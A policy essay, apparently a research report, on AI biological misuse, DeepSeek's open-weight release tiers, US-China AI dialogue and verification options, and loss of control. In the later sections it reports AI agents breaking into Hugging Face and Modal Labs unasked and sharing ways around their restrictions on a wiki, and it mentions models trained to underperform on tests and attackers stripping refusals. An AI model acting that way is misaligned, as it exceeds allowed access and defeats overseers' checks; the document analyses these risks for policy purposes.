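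DeepSeek must also consider releasing L2 models in stages. If it judges the remaining risk unacceptable in any tier, it will not go ahead. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists options including pausing the release, changing the version or removing the dangerous ability.

The test without server filters improves on testing only the hosted service, but the model still has its trained refusals, which a determined user can remove. Tse and colleagues recommend a test in which the developer retrains a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible, which is much closer to what an expert attacker would do.

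### A standard that moves with the competition

The tiers rank a model's danger relative to other models, so a model can drop to a lower tier without becoming any safer. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 100 on an invented biology scale and the best frontier model scores 120. A DeepSeek model that scores 110 is in L2. If Moonshot publishes an open-weight model that scores 112 a week later, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. A model in L3 will also usually drop to L2 within months, as frontier models improve. If DeepSeek withheld it only because it couldn't document a sufficient margin, it could then reconsider under the lighter conditions. L3 therefore works more like a delay than a permanent ban, unless the red-line analysis finds the risk unacceptable in absolute terms.

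DeepSeek's latest evaluation shows that the L1 tier might stop very little. Shortly before publishing the policy, DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of a V4 Pro model from August. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and hosted models in every area tested, which would apparently put it in L1 in every area. Yet the model beat human experts' scores on some biological tests, and Concordia AI thought it might reduce the knowledge needed for certain tasks, including troubleshooting laboratory work.

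A relative standard still has some use. If every open-weight developer used DeepSeek's tiers, no company could raise the best open-weight score without first passing an L2 review. DeepSeek also has to record both a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, which could reveal a series of small increases that each look harmless. But the other leading developers haven't adopted the tiers, and any of them can raise the baseline for DeepSeek. OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases has the same weakness.

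### Who checks DeepSeek?

An internal AI ethics committee supervises DeepSeek's risk management policy. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts as needed. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that the teams that evaluate safety must be independent of those that manage releases. That separation is useful, but several committee members come from departments that benefit when a model does well.

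The committee does not need a regulator's approval for its decisions, and DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek has promised that each model card, the document that accompanies a release, will list the risks it assessed, summarise the results and explain why it chose to publish the model. However, ChinaTechNews reports no commitment to publish the full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin. Without that analysis, outsiders would know that DeepSeek had found a margin but could not judge whether it was wide enough.

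Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek's model is the best outside check so far. DeepSeek paid for it, but agreed the fee in advance and couldn't review or veto the findings. Attackers who adapted their requests reduced the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Server-side filters restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. A downloaded copy runs without those filters, so it loses the most protection in biology.

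Concordia AI is not fully independent. It helped write the Shanghai framework, which DeepSeek's policy draws on for its red lines, and it sells evaluations to the companies it hopes will adopt such standards. It also tested the model only through DeepSeek's hosted interface, so it couldn't alter the weights as an attacker could. Still, publishing the results is a clear change. Digitimes cites a report that DeepSeek had completed an earlier evaluation of frontier risks without releasing the details, when Beijing's caution encouraged companies to keep such findings confidential.

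American developers also write most of their own rules, but some now have a legal duty to follow them. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. Zhang and colleagues want China to introduce a similar requirement. DeepSeek could still choose its own thresholds, but it would be accountable to someone else if it ignored them.

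### Moonshot, Alibaba and the industry's promises

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. A revised version in July 2025 added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five companies that hadn't signed the first version signed this one. The wording is vague, so it could cover biological weapons, but it doesn't oblige any company to test for them.

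Moonshot has taken a more concrete step, though in cybersecurity. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Removing the most obvious material has a limited effect, presumably because a model can work out a good deal about hacking from ordinary programming. But Moonshot gave up some performance to make an open-weight model less dangerous, before any Chinese law required it to. Filtering biology data in the same way would test whether the promising results of *Deep Ignorance* hold for a model of this size.

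Alibaba has withheld the weights of its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, without announcing a safety policy like DeepSeek's. Bloomberg reports that Alibaba launched the model in November only as a hosted service, and TechNode reports that it released the weights of a much smaller Qwen4 model in December. Alibaba's motive is probably commercial, since it sells cloud services, but an attacker still can't download Qwen4-Max.

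### Why China might want limits

China has its own good reasons to prevent biological misuse. An epidemic would endanger its population wherever it began, and its leaders have started to treat AI as a possible source of disasters. A national emergency plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That April, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

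The party's wish for political control also gives it a motive to regulate AI, but a government worried about dissent will focus on what chatbots tell its own citizens before it turns to what foreigners do with downloaded models.

Access to foreign markets may also give Chinese developers a reason to address these risks. DeepSeek's four risk areas closely match those in the European code of practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and manipulation. DeepSeek also uses the term "systemic risk", as the EU's AI Act does. The Shanghai framework covers similar ground, so DeepSeek may not have written its policy with the EU in mind, but a company that wants European customers has an obvious reason to use the EU's terms and categories. If this is part of the explanation, European rules are already influencing a Chinese developer without an agreement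 between governments.

The success of open models is the strongest motive against limits. Webster lists several ways these models benefit China. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, win goodwill, attract investors and talent, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. They also let companies with too few chips reach users they couldn't serve themselves, and undercut expensive American rivals. A strict rule on weights would sacrifice some of these benefits.

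### Will Beijing restrict open weights?

In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source and openness. Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi then spoke of the need to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

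Webster argues that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights whenever it chose, by law or by other means. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently didn't consider them an unacceptable risk. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead it to block releases, since the state watches domestic networks closely and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason for it to act.

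Biological risk could also lead China to restrict open-weight models. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, who expects that China may come to see these models as too dangerous to release once they approach the cyber and biological risks of Claude Mythos. More generally, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the Chinese leadership promotes growth when it feels technologically vulnerable and reasserts control when it feels strong. Chinese models are now close to the frontier, which suggests that tighter rules are due. But the chip shortage may keep Beijing feeling vulnerable, in which case American export controls could be delaying the restrictions that Washington wants.

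China seems unlikely to ban open weights completely while the benefits are so large. Officials seem more likely to press a company to hold back a particular model, and policies like DeepSeek's make that easier because officials could insist on a strict reading of the company's own red lines. Either measure would affect only future releases.

### Reasons for doubt

DeepSeek's policy is only days old, and the company has yet to withhold a model because of it. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such safety commitments when they conflict with commercial interests, and 程 asks how DeepSeek will measure its safety margin. Similar doubts apply to American companies, and Anthropic has replaced its original commitment to pause with a weaker one. But American developers face more public scrutiny from journalists, courts and former employees.

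CNAS makes a broader objection, arguing that the Communist Party treats advanced AI as an instrument of state power and doesn't tolerate independent centres of authority. If so, an ethics committee in Hangzhou could not resist officials who wanted a model published or its risks kept quiet. That is a good reason not to rely on the committee alone. But the party has its own interest in avoiding an epidemic, so the objection gives less reason to expect it to want dangerous biological help to be available.

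DeepSeek's next major release will provide better evidence of the policy's effect than the policy's text does. The model card should include the reasons for publishing the model, and outside testers can check the weights within days. If the new model can provide as much information about dangerous pathogens as its rivals, and does so as readily as DeepSeek-V3.1 did, the policy will have changed little for someone seeking a biological weapon.

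## Could China and the United States agree on limits and check them?

By early December 2026, China and the United States had agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit any model. A narrow agreement on biological misuse looks possible. A limit on publishing the weights of dangerous models would do the most against substitution and would be one of the easiest rules to check, although finding a violation after the weights were published would not undo the release.

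### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, and a State Department official led the American side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

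At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to the AI dialogue, but neither government appears to have published the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent promised there.

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue around 20 September, during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry confirmed it four days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade talks were an odd setting for any discussion of pathogens, because Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led them, are both economic officials.

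Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which differ slightly. The White House wrote that the next exchange of the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, Trump's preferred name for AI, would take place by November. The Chinese government called it the AI dialogue and wrote that the exchange would take place in November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. In mid-November, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

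It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who was asked for a date referred the reporter to "the competent department" (华尔街见闻, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said that the summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but five days later the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next session as scheduled for that month (Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). Neither government seems to have announced a separate session since.

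The results from Shenzhen were vague. Trump said both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent's main example of progress was an agreement that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Biological weapons do not seem to have come up, at least publicly. The two governments have not announced a test that models must pass, a rule on publishing weights or any right to inspect.

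### Five possible terms

Researchers from the two countries have agreed on more than their governments have. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, met in Beijing. Participants including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed several red lines. One was that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. At a meeting in Venice that September, the group called for research into methods every side could trust for verifying claims about AI.

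Abiri argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. An agreement on biological misuse could combine these duties with better warnings.

| Possible term | What an inspector could observe | What the check might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tests before release | Scores on agreed tests | Dangerous questions, or an unreleased model |
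| A common threshold for withholding weights | Whether a developer has published a model above it | Very little |
| Filtering of training data | What the finished model does not know | Commercial data, and a guide to what is dangerous |
| Incident warnings | Only the warnings that arrive | Users' identities, intelligence sources and ways past safeguards |
| Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups | Security rules, and the results of audits | Weaknesses that a spy could use |

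### Testing a model without sharing the questions

A good test of dangerous biological knowledge contains some of that knowledge, so neither government will want to share its questions with the other. They could instead agree on the subjects, difficulty and scoring, and each write its own questions. To check that the two tests were about equally hard, each government could run its own test on the same published models, and they could then compare the scores.

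Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can use instruments with software that recognises only controlled chemicals, so a factory does not have to reveal its other products. A test of an AI model could likewise report only whether the model exceeded an agreed limit.

The inspector also has to know that the model released is the one that was tested. This is easy to check for open weights. The tester publishes a hash of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters them. When the weights are released, anyone can compute the hash again and compare. This doesn't work for a hosted model, because customers never see the weights.

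A dishonest developer could also train a model to do badly on tests while keeping the ability. Researchers have built such models experimentally and found that a little further training usually brings the ability back. An inspector would therefore need permission to retrain a copy, which requires the weights. OpenAI would never give the weights of its best hosted model to Chinese officials. But a company about to publish a model's weights has much less to lose by letting inspectors examine them first, since everybody will soon have them. Inspection before release therefore suits open-weight models, which matter most for substitution.

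### A threshold for withholding weights

The two countries would need a fixed limit, unlike DeepSeek's tiers, which change with the competition. They would also have to set it above what published models can already do, because no agreement can withdraw those models.

Measurement error makes a precise limit hard to enforce. If a model answers about half of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.25/*n*), which is 5 percentage points for 100 questions and 2.5 for 400. On a 100-question test, two equally able models could differ by 10 points by chance. A government that accused a foreign developer of exceeding the limit by three points would therefore have weak evidence. The agreement would need long tests, and it would need to require further checks when a model scores within a set margin below the limit.

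A forbidden model would be much easier to discover once published than a weapons stockpile, which is more useful when kept secret. A company that publishes weights usually wants as many people as possible to use them. Laboratories in both countries could download the model, remove its refusals and test it within days.

Suppose a developer or government gains *G* by breaking a rule, faces a chance *p* of discovery, and loses *L* if discovered. It has a reason to comply only if *pL* is larger than *G*. For a secret laboratory, *p* may be 5%, so the loss has to be more than 20 times the gain. For published weights, *p* is close to 1, so a loss slightly larger than the gain is enough. That loss could be access to a market or to chips.

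Testing models after release would reveal violations too late. Inspectors who find banned weapons can have them destroyed, but thousands of people may have copied a model before anyone finishes testing it. Punishing the developer would discourage future violations but would not remove those copies, so inspection before release would be far more useful than a penalty afterwards.

### Inspecting what a model never learned

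Checking training data directly would be difficult. Developers train models on trillions of word fragments and consider the collection among their most valuable secrets. Some would also rather not reveal how they got it. Sharing a detailed list of the documents they removed would be worse, because an attacker would learn what to read.

Inspectors could test the finished model instead. If the filtering worked, the model should do badly on the dangerous subject even after its refusals are removed, and should need a lot of retraining to improve. *Deep Ignorance* measured this resistance in small models. Inspectors could measure it in a large model without seeing the original data, but they would have to retrain the model on dangerous material in a secure laboratory.

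Such a test can miss something if the inspectors ask about the wrong subjects, and a model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. In both cases the test would fail to measure the danger itself, but inspecting the training data would not necessarily reveal the problem either. An agreement should probably specify what a model must not be able to do and let the developer choose the method.

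### What should trigger a warning?

A government can use regular drills to test whether the other side answers the phone. But if it receives no warnings, it cannot easily tell whether there were no incidents or the other side did not report them.

A clear definition of what must be reported would make silence harder to justify, and diplomats could adapt the one health officials use. After China kept SARS secret, countries rewrote the international rules on reporting outbreaks. Since 2007, a government has had to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours if an outbreak meets any two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade. The AI channel could use a similar checklist, with questions about how much the model helped, whether the user tried to hide, and whether another country's model was involved. The health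 rules did not guarantee openness, though. Many critics think Chinese officials released information too slowly in the first weeks of Covid-19.

The content of a warning is also sensitive. A quick warning could have helped the company whose model was the fallback on the reselling platform that Anthropic found. But a full account might identify innocent scientists or show how the user got past the filters. The first message could therefore name only the model and the general type of misuse, and specialists could then decide what else to share.

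### Keeping models from terrorists

China and the United States already have a legal duty to keep biological weapons from terrorists. In 2004 both voted for United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every country to pass and enforce laws against non-state groups acquiring such weapons. The resolution also covers related materials and technology. It is debatable whether that includes AI models, but the resolution gives negotiators wording that both governments have accepted.

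For models, the duty would mean guarding unpublished weights against theft, checking the customers of hosted services, and not publishing the weights of models above the threshold. Each government could still use its own models as it liked, so the duty would restrict governments less than general arms control does and should be easier to accept.

The two countries would find it hard to check each other's security for model weights because each suspects the other of being the most likely thief. An American company that showed Chinese inspectors how it protects its weights could reveal how to steal them. The countries could agree on a common standard and let their own auditors apply it, but each would then have to trust the other's auditors. Testing customer checks is more practical because either government could do it without the other's help. It could have someone with invented credentials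 try to open an account, much as researchers have tried to order DNA.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a warning against relying on signed promises alone. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and China joined in 1984, but it has no inspectors. Members spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits until 2001, when the Bush administration rejected the draft. It argued that visits would put military and commercial secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats. The same objections would come up in any talks about AI limits.

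The Soviet Union helped write the treaty but greatly expanded its secret weapons programme after signing it. In 1979 a leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons laboratory but could not prove it, and Russia did not admit the military was responsible until 1992.

The Soviet Union was bound by an agreement the whole time, which is the most demanding of the four degrees of participation. Its case is good evidence that a signed treaty can have little effect when *p* is low. An AI agreement would have the same problem with a state laboratory that used an unfiltered model on its own computers, because inspectors would have nothing public to test. The Soviet case is much weaker evidence against a rule on published weights, because anyone can examine them.

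The convention still has some value. No government openly defends having biological weapons, and China and the United States don't have to negotiate a new definition of what they oppose. In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would work. AI might help analysts notice suspicious purchases or publications, but it cannot show them what is happening inside a closed laboratory.

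### Controls that China copied

The Australia Group is a more encouraging precedent. Its members, 42 countries and the European Union, agree informally on which chemical and biological materials and equipment need an export licence. The group began in 1985, after Iraq had used imported chemicals to make weapons, and added biological controls in the early 1990s. It has no treaty or inspectors, and each member applies the shared lists through its own laws.

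China isn't a member of the Australia Group, but in October 2002 it issued its own controls on biological materials and equipment, with lists much like the group's. American pressure probably helped, since Washington had been sanctioning Chinese firms over sensitive exports and President Jiang Zemin was about to visit President Bush in Texas. China also had its own reasons to want a reputation as a responsible supplier, and it could adopt the rules without joining a group it had no part in founding.

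This is parallel action, and it reduced the gap in supply more than China's membership of a treaty without inspectors could have done alone. Adopting a list does not guarantee its enforcement, and the United States kept accusing Chinese firms of dangerous sales. But Chinese police can at least act against a company that breaks a Chinese law.

The group also has a rule to prevent substitution. When one member refuses an export because the goods might contribute to a weapon, it tells the others, and they consult it before approving essentially the same sale. AI developers could do something similar with customers they ban for dangerous biological work. They would need safeguards for people banned by mistake, since one company's error could otherwise cut a scientist off from every model.

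The comparison is limited because customs officers can stop a crate of laboratory equipment and the supplier can refuse to send another, but a developer that has published a model's weights can no longer refuse to supply them. An arrangement like the Australia Group could still cover hosted services and unpublished models, and set common standards for future releases.

### Shared enemies and mutual suspicion

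China and the United States both have good reason to stop terrorists from starting an epidemic. Analysts who spoke to ABC News after the Washington summit also saw a shared interest, but they thought competition made substantial cooperation unlikely soon. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

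Cooperation on drugs suggests what is realistic. China controls some of the chemicals that criminals use to make fentanyl, an opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. In September the White House welcomed Chinese export controls on two more, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Like the parts of a biological defence, these chemicals have legitimate uses, and the controls cost Chinese firms some business. Beijing accepted them although most of the victims were abroad. But it has also used this cooperation as leverage. In August 2022 it suspended joint work on drugs because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan, and the work resumed only in late 2023. An AI incident channel could stop working for equally unrelated reasons. Terms that each country would want to keep out of self-interest are therefore safer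 than terms that depend on good relations.

Distrust is a particular problem in biology because defensive and offensive research can look alike. Developing a vaccine may require studying how a pathogen spreads, as may developing a weapon. Paxton argues that America's pursuit of AI superiority may make China suspicious of American intentions in biology. American officials usually mean economic and military advantage when they talk about winning in AI. But Chinese planners may notice that American companies withhold their models' biological abilities from the public while giving the government early access, and that testing those models requires government laboratories to collect dangerous questions and remove safeguards. American officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese testing programme.

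Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has suggested that American intelligence fed Moscow false hints of a secret American biological weapons programme during the Cold War, and that these hints encouraged the Soviet one. The evidence is incomplete, and Soviet leaders had other motives. Garthoff's account still makes Paxton's worry plausible, because governments that expect the other side to cheat have a reason to cheat first.

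Recent American statements and actions have done little to reassure Beijing. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened chip controls again. Both may be justified on other grounds, but they don't help show that a limit on weights is aimed at terrorists rather than at China.

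A few inexpensive measures could reduce the suspicion. Each government could describe in general terms how it tests AI for biological risks, say which institution runs the tests, and invite the other's scientists to discuss methods. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are already supposed to exchange yearly declarations about some of their laboratories, although many don't submit them. Declarations can't prove that a country has no weapons programme, but they make the other side less likely to mistake harmless work for one.

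### What if a third country builds the model?

An agreement between China and the United States would cover most of today's strongest models, but not all. France's Mistral already publishes capable models that refuse few dangerous requests, and as computing gets cheaper, more countries will be able to build models that exceed any fixed threshold.

The earlier substitution formula gives a rough estimate of the agreement's effect. In the formula's worst case, refusals withhold only 9% of the uplift. If China and the United States stop publishing the most dangerous weights, and the best model from elsewhere gives 70% of the uplift, refusals withhold about 33%. Once a third country catches up, the figure falls back to 9%. The agreement would therefore allow more time, possibly much more, to prepare other defences, but its benefit would be temporary.

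Fentanyl is also a discouraging example, because China's controls moved the supply without ending it. After China banned the whole class of fentanyl drugs in 2019, direct shipments to the United States fell sharply. Mexican groups then made more fentanyl themselves, largely from Chinese chemicals.

But developers in third countries depend heavily on China and the United States. Many adapt Chinese open-weight models or train on American chips, often in American companies' data centres. If the two governments kept the most dangerous weights unpublished, developers elsewhere would have less to adapt. The two governments could also make sales of chips and cloud computing conditional on the same tests. Other governments would object to rules they had not helped to write, but they would be more likely to cooperate if the tests were open to their own scientists and applied equally to American and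 Chinese companies.

Rivals have started a wider agreement before, when the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of what became the Biological Weapons Convention in August 1971. Other countries then negotiated changes and joined. The current American position makes it difficult for the United States and China to do the same with AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said after the Washington summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

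## Does the biological example hold for the rest of frontier AI governance?

The argument about China generalizes from one example to all frontier AI governance. That step works best for harms where someone refused by one model can get help from another. It works less well for cyberattacks, because strong models also help defenders, and not at all for accidents inside American companies, which American rules can reduce whatever China does. If people lost control of a very advanced system, it would probably happen first at one of the leading developers, most of which are American. But if those developers slowed down for long, they would lose their lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

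### Four harms compared

How much one country can do about a harm depends on who causes it, whether they can switch systems, and whether the country's own measures protect people anyway.

| Harm | Who causes it | Can they switch systems? | Do one country's measures help anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | A user who wants a weapon | Yes, to the least guarded capable model | Partly, through the capability lag and defences such as DNA screening |
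| Cyberattack | A user, often a criminal or a state | Yes | Partly, and defenders with early access can repair software |
| Accidents and intrusions by a company's own systems | The developer | The question doesn't arise | Yes, for accidents at that country's companies |
| Loss of control | The developer of a very advanced system | No, but a less careful developer can build a similar system | Yes, while that country's developers lead |

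Biological misuse fits the argument best, because a single capable model with weak safeguards can undo much of the care that other developers take.

### Cyberattacks and the defenders' head start

If a model refuses to help someone with a cyberattack, they can also switch to another model, and they may gain more by switching than someone who wants a pathogen. Hacking has no laboratory stage, so a model can do much of the work itself. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones at hacking.

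But the ability to find flaws in software is just as useful for repairing them, and one good repair protects everyone who installs it. Suppose defenders get a new model at once, while attackers wait *L* months for an equally good open-weight model. If owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers every *h* months, a share 2^(−*L*/*h*) of the originally vulnerable computers is still vulnerable when attackers get their model. If *h* is one month, a three-month lag leaves an eighth of them vulnerable, and a six-month lag leaves a sixty-fourth.

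These figures are invented and probably too hopeful, because some owners never update their software and a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was. Still, defenders get this benefit even if Chinese models have no safeguards. Biology has no repair as quick as a software update. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage and the catastrophe could be much greater.

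Hosting a model also lets a company catch attackers. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) describes a case from November 2025 in which Anthropic detected a suspected Chinese state-linked group using Claude to automate a spying campaign against roughly 30 organisations. The group could presumably have used a Chinese model instead, so American monitoring was useful even though alternatives existed. Chinese models have improved a great deal since then, and a similar group might choose one today.

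### Accidents at the developers themselves

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had asked them to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names Modal Labs as a second victim. According to Khalid, nearly 700 agents took part. Earlier, in the spring, OpenAI agents had posted roughly 18,000 messages on a disused German wiki, where they shared ways around their restrictions. Khalid notes that neither incident involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer.

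Substitution doesn't apply to this incident, because there was no user to refuse. OpenAI could have prevented the harm by containing its agents better, whatever DeepSeek or Moonshot did. If American companies cause a share *a* of such incidents, and rules prevent a share *c* of those, the total number of incidents falls by *ac*. With invented values of 80% for *a* and 50% for *c*, it falls by 40%, and carelessness at Chinese companies would not cancel that reduction.

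American states have begun to write rules of this kind. According to Brookings, California's law covers only about five to eight companies, all with annual revenues above $500 million, and sets penalties for violations. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028 (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) calls the summer's incidents a "warning shot."

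The federal approach is voluntary. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its terms. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reports protections against unintended access to systems, which was the problem in July. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarising the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company can ignore a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient, so the accord is a poor substitute for a law. But either can work without China's signature.

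China's participation would still help somewhat. A Chinese company's agents could break into an American company, as OpenAI's agents did, and a quick warning from Beijing would limit the damage.

### Losing control of an advanced system

Loss of control means people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that acts against their wishes. The July incident was a small and temporary example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a guess about models that did not exist when he wrote, but his company has had similar, less severe incidents.

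Such a system could come from any country able to train one, and the damage would spread to other countries. But as long as American companies lead, they will probably be the first to build seriously dangerous models, so their conduct matters most, and American law can regulate it.

American safety research could also make Chinese models safer. The Center for American Progress suggests that the United States might publish its methods for controlling models even if China publishes nothing, since Chinese developers could use them in their open-weight models. This would help only if those developers used the methods, but they have little reason to want a model they cannot control.

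Even if American developers are careful, a less careful developer can build a similar system later. Suppose American developers lead by *L* months and slow to a fraction *f* of their normal speed, while Chinese developers continue at normal speed. Chinese developers catch up after *L*/(1 − *f*) months. By then the Americans have made *fL*/(1 − *f*) months of normal progress, so slowing down has given them *L* extra months for safety work. With a six-month lead, the Americans would be caught after 12 months at half speed or 24 months at three-quarters speed. In both cases they gain only six months for safety work before they lose their lead.

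The gain would be larger if Chinese progress also slowed, which is plausible because Chinese developers learn from American models and research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) likewise estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months. They think a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up, unless the two could enforce it worldwide.

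### Would safety rules hand China the lead?

A separate argument against American safety rules is that they would help China win the AI race. It has four premises.

1. Safety rules slow American developers.
2. Chinese developers do not slow down as much.
3. The difference is large enough to cost the United States its lead.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers the rules prevent.

Bessent holds the fourth premise strongly. In June he ranked the risk of China getting ahead on AI above safety and job losses (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). The same day, he rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Companies have made the argument too. OpenAI has warned that even modest compliance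 requirements could "undermine our national security" by slowing progress, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes the argument.

There is little good evidence on what safety rules cost. AEI, an American think tank, thinks AI legislation could cost billions of dollars across the economy, but calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) cites a figure of up to $35,000 a year for a company complying with the EU's AI Act, not counting certification. That is less than 0.01% of revenue for the companies under California's law, though testing a frontier model thoroughly must cost far more. The same paper cites an estimate that regulation reduced economic growth by around 0.8% a year from 1980 to 2012, but this covers regulation in general, so it is a poor guide to rules for a handful of AI companies.

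Different rules in every state would add to the burden, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state bills and international approaches are converging on requiring companies to publish safety frameworks. A company may therefore be able to use much of the same work to comply with each.

Delay is probably the more serious drawback. Export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026). That is a large part of a lead of three to eight months.

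But a company can continue its research while it waits to release a model. If the government held every release for 30 days, the lead in public models would shrink by 30 days once, however many models followed. It would keep shrinking only if each review also delayed work on the next model. Accidents cause delays too. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training after the July incidents, so a rule that prevented such an accident might cause a shorter delay than the accident would.

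The second premise is partly true in the United States, where the government's review restricts hosted American models but does not cover Chinese open-weight ones. This is a better reason to test all models equally than to test none.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions the fourth premise. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which abilities it would need to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slight advantage in AI models would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, argues that the economic gains will come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. If so, a country can get most of those gains without having the best model.

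Bessent's fear makes the most sense if AI soon starts to improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months becomes decisive. But in that case developers would also find it hardest to keep control of their systems, so it would be a bad time to drop the rules.

### Is racing worth it for the winner?

The answer depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing carries substantial risks even for the winner, which gives every leading country a reason to cooperate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that humans losing control of a system could be far worse than the other dangers of a race.

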